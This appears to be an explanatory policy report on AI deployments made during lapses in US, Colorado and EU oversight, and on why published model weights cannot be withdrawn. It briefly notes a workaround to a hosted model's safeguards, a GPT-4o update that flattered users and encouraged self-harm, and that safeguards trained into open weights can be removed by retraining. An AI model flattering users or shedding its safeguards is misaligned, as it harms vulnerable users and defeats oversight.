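# Irreversible AI deployments during temporary gaps in regulatory oversight

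## What counts as an irreversible deployment and a gap in oversight

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order restricting two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and moved that evening to switch both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In September, the Chinese developer Z.AI published the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an online index of such releases, showed 410,100 downloads in about the first week, and nobody can switch those copies off.

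Whether a deployment can be reversed matters most while the law is changing. Governments repeal, delay and suspend rules on AI, and sometimes bring them back. A gap in oversight is a period in which a rule that applied, or was due to apply, is not in force and nothing equivalent replaces it. An irreversible deployment is a release or installation whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or harm once the rule returns. Problems arise when a company makes an irreversible deployment during a gap in oversight.

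Whether a deployment is irreversible depends largely on where the model is stored. A hosted model, like Fable 5, stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, and people use it over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, like GLM-5.3.

### A gap is different from a field that nobody regulated

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion framework, export rules that included a new control on sending the weights of the most advanced models abroad. On May 13, before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the department began rescinding it and told its officials not to enforce it. This left a gap in oversight of those weights, because no other rule replaced the planned control. The gap was narrower for chips, because older export controls stayed in force. There was no gap for published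 weights, which the framework had never covered.

Much of the current argument about open models is therefore about a field without rules, not a gap in oversight. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's chief technology officer writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the weeks before September 2026. The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for new models, but the review apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

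Whether a rule lapsed or never existed matters even if the released model is the same either way, partly because a lapsed rule leaves behind a text, an agency that knows how to apply it, and companies that had begun to prepare. It also leaves an official act that somebody can challenge in court. A judge who finds a repeal unlawful can bring the old rule back, but has much less to work with if no rule ever existed.

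Non-enforcement is hard to classify. When an agency publicly promises not to enforce its own rule, the effect is much the same as a repeal, but the rule stays on the books and a later administration could start enforcing it without writing a new one.

### The legal instruments

How easily a gap in oversight opens depends on the kind of rule involved. The terms used here come from US federal law, though other legal systems have close equivalents.

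A president can immediately revoke a predecessor's executive orders (formal instructions to the executive branch) but cannot alone repeal a statute (a law passed by a legislature). *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes work by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of Congress, that explains this difference. An agency rule falls in between. A government body writes it under powers granted by a statute, and normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before issuing or withdrawing it. A rescission is the formal withdrawal of a rule or order by the body that issued it.

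A notice requirement for federal contractors shows how often an executive order can come and go. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered contractors to post notices telling employees that the law did not require them to join a union. President Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, President George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and President Obama ended it again in January 2009. Nobody in 1993 could have known that the first gap would be temporary. That eight-year gap did little lasting damage because contractors could quickly put the notices back up, though any worker who joined a union during it without knowing there was a choice could not undo those years of membership.

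Courts can also block rules or bring them back into force. An injunction is an order that forbids or requires conduct, and a preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. A stay suspends a rule or a judgment while judges review its legality. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies must act, lets courts "postpone the effective date of an agency action" during a lawsuit, according to an article in the law and policy journal Just Security. Vacatur goes further and annuls the rule or decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025).

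Any of these court orders can open or close a gap, depending on its target. Vacating a safety rule opens a gap. Vacating the rescission of that rule ordinarily restores it, but the rule stops applying again if a higher court stays the judgment. A company may face several of these reversals in a single lawsuit.

Since 2025, a gap may also cover some companies and not others. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally lack the authority to issue universal injunctions, which bar the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. These injunctions had been common. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* identified 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in roughly the first five months of the second Trump administration. After the ruling, an injunction may free the company that sued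 while its competitors still have to comply. It is disputed whether stays and vacatur still apply to everyone. The government argues that a stay should protect only the parties to the case, Just Security's contributors argue the opposite, and Congressional Research Service analysts think that vacatur's legal status may become less secure.

### Three questions about reversibility

Reversibility comes in degrees. Even published weights vary, because a very large model usually runs in commercial data centers, where a takedown request has some chance of working, while a small one runs on a laptop. A 2024 report by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treats size and use as important to whether such legal means succeed. Three questions help to place a given deployment:

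1. Can anyone withdraw it?
2. At what cost, and how fast?
3. Do its effects remain after withdrawal?

A hosted deployment is easier to reverse than an open-weight release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a company hosting a model can limit its use, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The company loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI co-wrote that framework with the safety organization Concordia AI two months after publishing the weights of its own model, GLM-5.3.

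Withdrawing a deployment can cause harm even when the withdrawal looks clean. The June order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the two models, wherever they were, including the company's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, which had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, argued that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Access began to return on July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). American users, whom the order did not target, lost the service for 19 days. The damage would have been greater if Anthropic had not kept its less powerful models running as a fallback. Companies are now building Claude, Anthropic's family of models, into systems that banks and airlines rely on, where a sudden withdrawal could stop work that has no fallback.

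The third question is what remains after a model is withdrawn. Switching off a hosted model stops new use, but the code it has already written remains, as does the knowledge of any security flaw that a user found with its help. Society can only adapt to such effects, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient work against AI risks.

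The entries below give rough answers to the questions for four common kinds of deployment. Those on built-in systems and chips are the least certain because they depend heavily on the organization or buyer.

| Deployment | Can anyone withdraw it? | Cost and speed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No. The developer can delete its own page, but not other people's copies | Deleting the page is quick and cheap, and changes little | Every copy, and every model that others have built from one |
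| Hosted model | Yes: the developer or the cloud provider | Hours. Users lose the service at once | Output that people already have, such as code |
| AI built into an organization's work | Usually, by the organization or its supplier | Days if an older system can stand in, perhaps months or more if not | Past decisions, and staff who no longer know the old way of working |
| Exported chips | Rarely. A government can stop the next shipment, but needs help abroad to recover the last | Slow and uncertain | Working hardware, and the models that its owners trained on it |

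The definition depends on what cost is acceptable, and people will disagree about that. A regulator might call a bank's AI system reversible because the bank could remove it in a year, while the bank might say that a year without it would be ruinous. Courts apply a stricter and narrower test when they decide whether to step in early. They ask whether a harm is irreparable, meaning that no later judgment or payment could remedy it.

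### Why a short gap can matter

Copying a model takes much less time than restoring an agency rule. DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, takes up about 1.3 terabytes, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Downloading it takes about three hours on a one-gigabit connection. Restoring an agency rule requires a proposal, a comment period, a final text and often a lawsuit, which takes months at best and can take years. A president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, but restoring one may have to wait for an election.

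Exposure from a hosted model grows with each day that the rule is not in force, and largely stops when the rule returns. With published weights, exposure depends almost entirely on whether the release falls inside the gap, because a model published during a one-week gap is as public afterwards as one published during a three-year gap.

Open models are released often enough that even a short gap in oversight is likely to include some. Interconnects' picks include eleven released between August 24 and September 5, 2026. Some are small or specialized and would not concern a regulator. But the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, estimates the delay at two to five months, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), and Mozilla estimates 4.4 months. During a six-month gap, abilities that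 only closed models had at the start could therefore become available to anyone with the hardware to run an open model.

Evidence of a model's dangers also tends to come late. NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after release. A regulator who waits for that evidence before restoring a rule will usually be too late to prevent the model's release.

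A gap in oversight adds risk only through releases that developers would not have made otherwise. NTIA calls this marginal risk, and it counts only the risk beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. If comparable weights have already been widely downloaded, one more release changes little. 凤凰网 reports that Chinese models hold most of the places among the most popular open models on Hugging Face, so a lapse in an American rule may matter less than it first appears. A short gap is most dangerous when a developer has a model clearly more capable than any public one and only the lapsed rule had kept the developer from releasing it.

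### Delay has irreversible costs too

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it next year, but the delay can cause losses that a later release cannot undo. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a small open model that runs on a phone without a signal. If a rule had held that model back for a season, a later release would not have saved that season's crop.

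A similar argument comes from computer security. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August argues that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If a hospital loses its records to an attack because its security team lacked a good enough model, lifting the restriction afterward cannot undo the loss. But attackers can download the same weights, so the argument works only if openness helps defenders more than attackers.

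Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the June order. It said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this argument, having just lost its newest product, but its point about the standard holds up. It doubts that any developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such workarounds, so a rule that tolerates none of them would keep every new model off the market.

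Losses from delay usually stop growing when the delay ends, while people can misuse published weights for as long as the copies are useful. That is a reason to worry more about releases than about delays, but a weak one for a small crop-disease model, which could do little harm in anyone's hands. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to open models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the current frontier.

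## How gaps in AI oversight open, from repeal to legacy exemptions

Since January 2025, governments in the United States and Europe have opened gaps in AI oversight in at least five ways, only two of which began with a repeal. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend a law that a company had challenged in court, the European Union moved a deadline, and the White House designed a safety review that leaves out models that cannot be recalled. How a gap opens also affects how completely it can close. For instance, a legacy exemption, which frees products already on the market from a new or restored rule, can keep some of them exempt permanently.

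### Revoking an executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defense, to make companies report on their most powerful models. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or intended to, had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Few if any models had used that much computing by then, so the requirement mainly affected future models. Because it applied during training, officials could have learned of a dangerous model before its release.

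President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House formally notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025) on March 17, eight weeks after the duty ended.

Revoking Order 14110 did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. A follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) directed White House officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions based on Order 14110, so some of them could remain in effect for a while. The reporting duty ended with the revocation because nothing else required the reports.

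For more than sixteen months, the federal government adopted no general replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. But the agreements did not cover other leading developers or make test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

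On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of AI models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order also states that its review section does not authorize a compulsory license for new models. The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump had already postponed the signing once, on May 21, because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

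The review is a weak substitute for the old reports. Companies can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service adds that officials might define the covered models too narrowly or find the review period too short to spot a problem. The review is also narrower in subject, since its classified tests measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, while the 2023 order also addressed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

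Ten days after Trump signed that order, his government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions did not legally contradict the order, because its language on licensing applies only to its own review section and leaves agencies' other powers alone. So a government can still act during a gap in oversight. Many companies would probably prefer a standing rule that tells developers in advance what to do, but even without one, the government could take a product away from every customer in an evening.

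The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, followed on September 29. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
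2. An internal team tests whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator tests them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

This covers more subjects than the June order and reaches further inside the companies. It creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

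The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and release several more models before anyone outside has checked its controls.

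European law partly fills the gap in American oversight. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and according to the law firm Cooley, the act also applies to foreign companies that put AI on the EU market. American developers who sell there have therefore had a European regulator during much of the gap.

The federal reporting duty has not come back, and a future president could drop its voluntary successor as quickly as Trump dropped Order 14110. A statute would be much harder to remove. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the June order and said he would go further, with a bill he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced to make government reviews of advanced AI systems compulsory.

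### Withdrawing a rule before a replacement exists

The AI Diffusion Rule, an export framework the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, never reached its main compliance date of May 15. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and it included the first US control on closed model weights.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the rule sorted countries into three groups. Chips could go to 19 low-risk destinations largely without restriction. The rule effectively barred exports to 25 embargoed destinations, including China. Every other country could receive chips up to a set amount.

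On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the department dropped the rule and promised a replacement. The administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries. Several large US technology firms had made similar complaints, though other AI companies had publicly supported the rule.

The department did issue three sets of guidance that day, based on the older export rules. One warned companies anywhere in the world that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break US law. Another explained when supplying computing power to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs might need a license. The third listed warning signs that a buyer was diverting chips. Steptoe read this as a change of strategy rather than a broad retreat. That seems right for China, where the older controls already imposed most of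 the restrictions, but the guidance replaced little of the new rule for countries that only that rule would have covered.

A draft successor to the Biden framework took nine months to appear. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department posted the draft for review by other agencies on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. The draft had considered making exports of 200,000 chips or more depend on foreign investment in US data centers or on security guarantees. The department had called the Biden framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and promised something much simpler, but people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to lead the world in AI while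 protecting national security.

That disagreement helps explain why this kind of gap can last. Officials can remove a rule if they agree that it is bad, but to replace it they must also agree on what they want. In this case, they announced the removal before they had agreed on a replacement. The administration could have avoided the gap by keeping the old rule in force until the new one was ready, but it would have had to enforce a rule it considered harmful, perhaps for a year.

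The gap was still open when the department withdrew its draft, ten months after it had stopped enforcing the old rule. The department could still act case by case, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic went beyond the Diffusion Rule in one respect by restricting foreigners' use of a hosted model, not just the export of its weights. But the order applied to one company and lasted less than three weeks.

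Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A weight control restored after a closed model's weights have gone abroad would be similarly limited, although a company that still holds them in its own foreign data center can at least delete them.

### Suspending a law during a lawsuit

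Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, was the broadest state law on how businesses use AI to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. It gave developers and users of these systems a duty of care to avoid discrimination. Businesses also had to run risk-management programs, assess the impact of their systems, review them every year and tell people when AI was involved.

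None of this has taken effect. Polis had reservations when he signed the law and pressed for changes. The legislature tried and failed to amend its substance in 2025, but delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products. The US Justice Department moved to join xAI's side on April 24. The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose job was to defend the law, joined them in asking the court to pause it. Lawmakers were already negotiating a rewrite, and Weiser told the court he did not intend to enforce either version until he had finished writing the detailed rules.

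Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the stay on April 27. Under its terms, quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2026), xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction after the attorney general adopts final rules for the law or any replacement. Colorado cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The stay has no fixed end date. Suppose Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, 2026, xAI files on January 28, and the judge takes until March 31 to decide. The stay would run until April 14, 2027, even if xAI loses. If the judge took six months to decide, the stay would last longer.

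The order delays enforcement and also protects companies from penalties, and even investigation, for anything they do up to that fourteenth day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). If the order only paused enforcement, a cautious company might still follow the law in case the state later investigated its past conduct. The Colorado order removes that reason to comply. If a lender had adopted an untested credit model in July 2026, the attorney general could not have penalized it under the AI Act, however the lawsuit ended.

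The pause may not have been a bad bargain for the state, since Weiser had no plans to enforce the law soon and the legislature was about to replace it. But the people affected by these decisions had no part in the agreement. Because both sides agreed to the pause, the judge did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional. The parties also did not have to argue over whose harm would be harder to repair, as they would have if the state had opposed a preliminary injunction. Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado under existing civil rights law, but the duty to look for it beforehand has lapsed.

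Lawmakers introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and both chambers had passed it by May 9. Polis said publicly that he would sign it, and it would take effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that supported strong state rules, lists what the bill removes: the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Businesses must still tell people when they use an automated system in a consequential decision. After a refusal, they have 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. People can correct wrong data and, where it is commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. Businesses must keep records for three years. But many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

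The gap will therefore close only partly on January 1, 2027, or later if the stay also delays the new law. It might, because the stay's timetable refers to rules for any replacement law. But the stay may matter less than it seems, because EPIC thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

Each postponement of the Colorado law was short enough to look temporary but gave opponents time to seek another. Companies that had started preparing impact assessments for February 2026 did work that the final law did not require, so some of them will surely put off preparing the next time a state sets a deadline.

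### Postponing duties and exempting what is already on the market

The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties start in stages. Those for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. High-risk systems include AI for choosing job applicants, grading students, assessing credit and helping the police. Providers have to show that such systems meet the Act's requirements, normally by following harmonized standards, which are detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write.

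The Act's standards were unfinished, and companies and member states had complained that nobody could prove compliance without them. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, arguing that changes would make the Act's introduction "timely, smooth, and proportionate". Parliament approved an amended text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

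Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices have until August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

The delay can have lasting effects because Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Cooley, the exemption applies by type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model if the design stays materially the same. Postponing the date when the duties apply therefore also enlarged the exemption.

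Under the original timetable, a company launching applicant-ranking software in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from the first sale. The amended timetable delays those duties by 16 months, and products launched during the delay can stay exempt indefinitely, so the company could still be selling the same software in 2032 without meeting them. A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 must comply in full.

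The main objection to the postponement is a good one. If the problem was that standards did not exist, the remedy was to give companies more time and require everyone to comply once the standards were ready. Missing standards justify a later deadline for software launched in March 2027, but not an exemption that still applies in 2032, when the standards will presumably have existed for years. The exemption also rewards companies that hurry products out before the deadline and discourages them from improving those products afterwards. In 2029, a provider that finds a fairer way to rank applicants might not adopt it if the change would bring the whole system under the Act.

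The damage may be limited for several reasons. AI products change often, and a provider that replaces the model inside its software would probably have made a significant change. Customers may also demand systems that meet the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age. Cooley lists that date among the amendment's extensions, but the 2024 Act had already set it for older systems. These factors do little in the case of a private employer that buys a system in 2027 and has no reason to replace it.

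Lawmakers had alternatives to the indefinite exemption for older high-risk systems, and they used two of them in the same amendment. The Act requires AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark their output in a machine-detectable form. New systems had to comply from August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2, so that gap has now closed. The amendment also bans AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2 as well, with no exemption for older systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, it covers providers of general tools only if such output is foreseeable and they lack reasonable safeguards.

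AI in machinery such as industrial robots could produce another gap. The amendment removes it from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk duties and leaves it to the EU's separate machinery law, which still needs new requirements for AI. Cooley reads the amendment as obliging the Commission to write these requirements, while Lewis Silkin reads it as allowing the Commission to do so. If the Commission has not written them by August 2028, when the high-risk duties would have applied, no equivalent duties will be in place.

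### Leaving a class of models out

On August 4, 2026, White House staff showed the finished framework for the voluntary review in Order 14409 to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. This excludes open models, and one clause rules out any reading of the framework that would restrict them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exclusion, citing three people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. The difference matters little while the review is voluntary, since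 a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to volunteer.

All of this rests on anonymous accounts, because the White House has kept the framework secret. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as unclear. Officials have cited national security and ongoing changes to the document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but sees none for hiding how the program works. The secrecy is a particular problem because a developer that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether the review covers its model.

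No rule on open models lapsed in August 2026, so the new framework did not itself open a gap in oversight, but there is a gap compared with Order 14110. That 2023 order required companies to report based on how much computing they used in training, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. Probably no open model had crossed the threshold by January 2025, so the loss was small at the time, but it has grown as open models have improved. The government's 2026 review does not even invite developers of very large open models to volunteer, though the 2023 order would have required them to report.

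Supporters of the exclusion can point out that open models trail the best closed ones, so a review of the most advanced systems will catch any given ability in a closed model first. There are commercial reasons too. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, stresses the lower costs of open models for many kinds of business. A review that deterred American developers from publishing weights would also leave open models to Chinese developers, whose models Americans could still download.

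Still, the exclusion gets the priorities backwards. The government reviews hosted models, which their developers can switch off or patch after release, but skips open-weight models, which nobody can. Review before release is close to the only safeguard for an open-weight model, while a hosted model has several. Open models also lag closed ones by only a few months. If a review in August found a dangerous ability in a closed model, an open model might well have it by the following spring, and nobody would have asked its developer to wait 30 days. A wait that short would be a small burden for most developers.

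The September accord partly addresses this. Meta signed it, and so did Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models. Its checks apply to frontier models in general, so both companies have promised to monitor what their models can do during training and to let an outside auditor test their controls. But they cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer, so the checks before publication matter most.

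The White House may extend the review to open-weight models. Officials told companies at the August meeting that this was under consideration, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. An extension would close the gap only for later releases.

### Which gaps have closed

Of the gaps described here, only the four-month gap for marking AI output has closed completely. In the table, each gap starts on the day a rule stopped applying or would have started to apply. The last column shows each gap's status in early December 2026 unless it names another date.

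| Gap | Start | End | Length | What companies could deploy meanwhile | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports on the most powerful models (Order 14110) | January 20, 2025 | None set | Over 22 months so far | Any model, without telling the federal government about its training or safety tests | Closed in part, by voluntary measures |
| US export rule on chips and closed weights | May 15, 2025 | None set by March 13, 2026 | 10 months by then | Closed weights sent abroad, and chips sent to countries that older controls did not reach | Open in March 2026 |
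| Colorado's AI Act | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027, or later if the stay holds back the new law | At least 11 months | Systems for hiring, lending and housing decisions, without impact assessments | Open, and due to close in part |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months | Systems for recruitment, education, credit and policing, which can stay on sale afterwards if their design does not change significantly | Open, and due to close for new designs |
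| EU duties on AI safety components in products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months | Toys and medical devices with such components, on the same terms | Not yet begun |
| EU marking of AI output by older systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months | Generators already on the market, without machine-readable marks | Closed |
| US review of open-weight models | August 2026 | None set | 4 months so far | Any open-weight model, without federal review | Open |

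## Why published model weights cannot be withdrawn

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face on July 27, 2026, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. 李's *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区* (2026) reports that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download it half an hour before it appeared. Moonshot could have cancelled the release at any time before the files became public. Other people then began to copy them, and the company lost control in stages.

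### How copies spread

The first copies of a model's weights are ordinary downloads, which the developer can stop by deleting the page. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads can slow a model's spread but cannot undo its release. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and take a few hours to download on a fast connection. To undo the release, Moonshot would have had to delete the page before anyone finished downloading, which left it a few hours at most.

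Other people then upload mirrors, or copies on their own accounts or sites. For example, Unsloth, a firm that makes software for adapting models, has a copy of *DeepSeek-R1*, the best-known model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on its Hugging Face account. That copy would stay up even if DeepSeek deleted its own page. DeepSeek could ask Hugging Face to remove it, but some copies have no host to ask. NTIA pointed out that the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another.

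Changing a model's license has little effect on copies that people already have. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 license, which irrevocably lets anyone modify and redistribute them, so it could put stricter terms only on a later version. Some developers start with stricter terms. Moonshot's license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such terms can work on a large company, which has assets and a reputation to lose. But NTIA warned that restrictive licenses can be hard to enforce, and criminals have no reason to comply with them.

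Cloud companies also copy the weights and rent out access to them. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced on K3's first day that they were ready to run it, so their customers could use it without having the files or the hardware. Moonshot cannot see what those customers do, but the cloud companies can cut them off. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that banning a dangerous open model would not be futile, because American law applies to Hugging Face and to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is probably true of ordinary users and businesses, who would not go to much trouble to get a banned model. But a ban would barely affect a group that already had the files and enough chips to run them.

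People also change the weights. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that a model fits into less memory. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. For people who run models on their own computers, LM Studio's *deepseek-r1* download page offers distilled versions of R1 that need between 4 and 40 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for instance to teach it a language or a profession. Developers have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Hugging Face figures that 凤凰网 reported on December 1, 2026. Some developers start from a model that someone else has already adapted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through at least two rounds of changes.

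A developer that finds a flaw after publishing a model's weights can release a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues note, the fix works only if users choose to adopt it. Anyone who had fine-tuned the flawed version would have to repeat that work on the new one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, which the company could not have taken back.

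Private copies are the hardest to trace. The University of Massachusetts keeps DeepSeek-R1 and 15 other DeepSeek models on a research computing cluster. UMass Unity's *DeepSeek* gives the download date as February 10, 2025, three weeks after R1's release. Outsiders know about that copy because the university lists it, but most companies have no reason to publish such a list, so a developer trying to withdraw a model would not know whom to ask.

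Some people make private copies because nobody can withdraw them. When K3 came out, the founder of OsmanticAI, a North American startup, called it a local version of Fable 5 and urged people to download it so that nobody could take it away, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放*. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 because of a government order. An order against a hosted model can therefore push some of its users toward models that are much harder to restrict.

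Nobody knows how many copies of a published model exist. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists 68.3 million downloads of the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, by May 23, 2026, along with 37.8 million of gpt-oss-120b and 24.8 million of DeepSeek-R1. These counts include every request for the files, so a software test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees, and some people download models from other sites. The number of people and organizations holding gpt-oss-20b is surely far below 68 million, but OpenAI would have to reach all of them to withdraw it.

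### Whether safeguards survive

People who run their own copy of a model can leave out the filters a hosting company would add and strip out the marks that EU law now requires on AI output. The only safeguards left are those the developer has trained into the weights, and other people can remove those by retraining the model.

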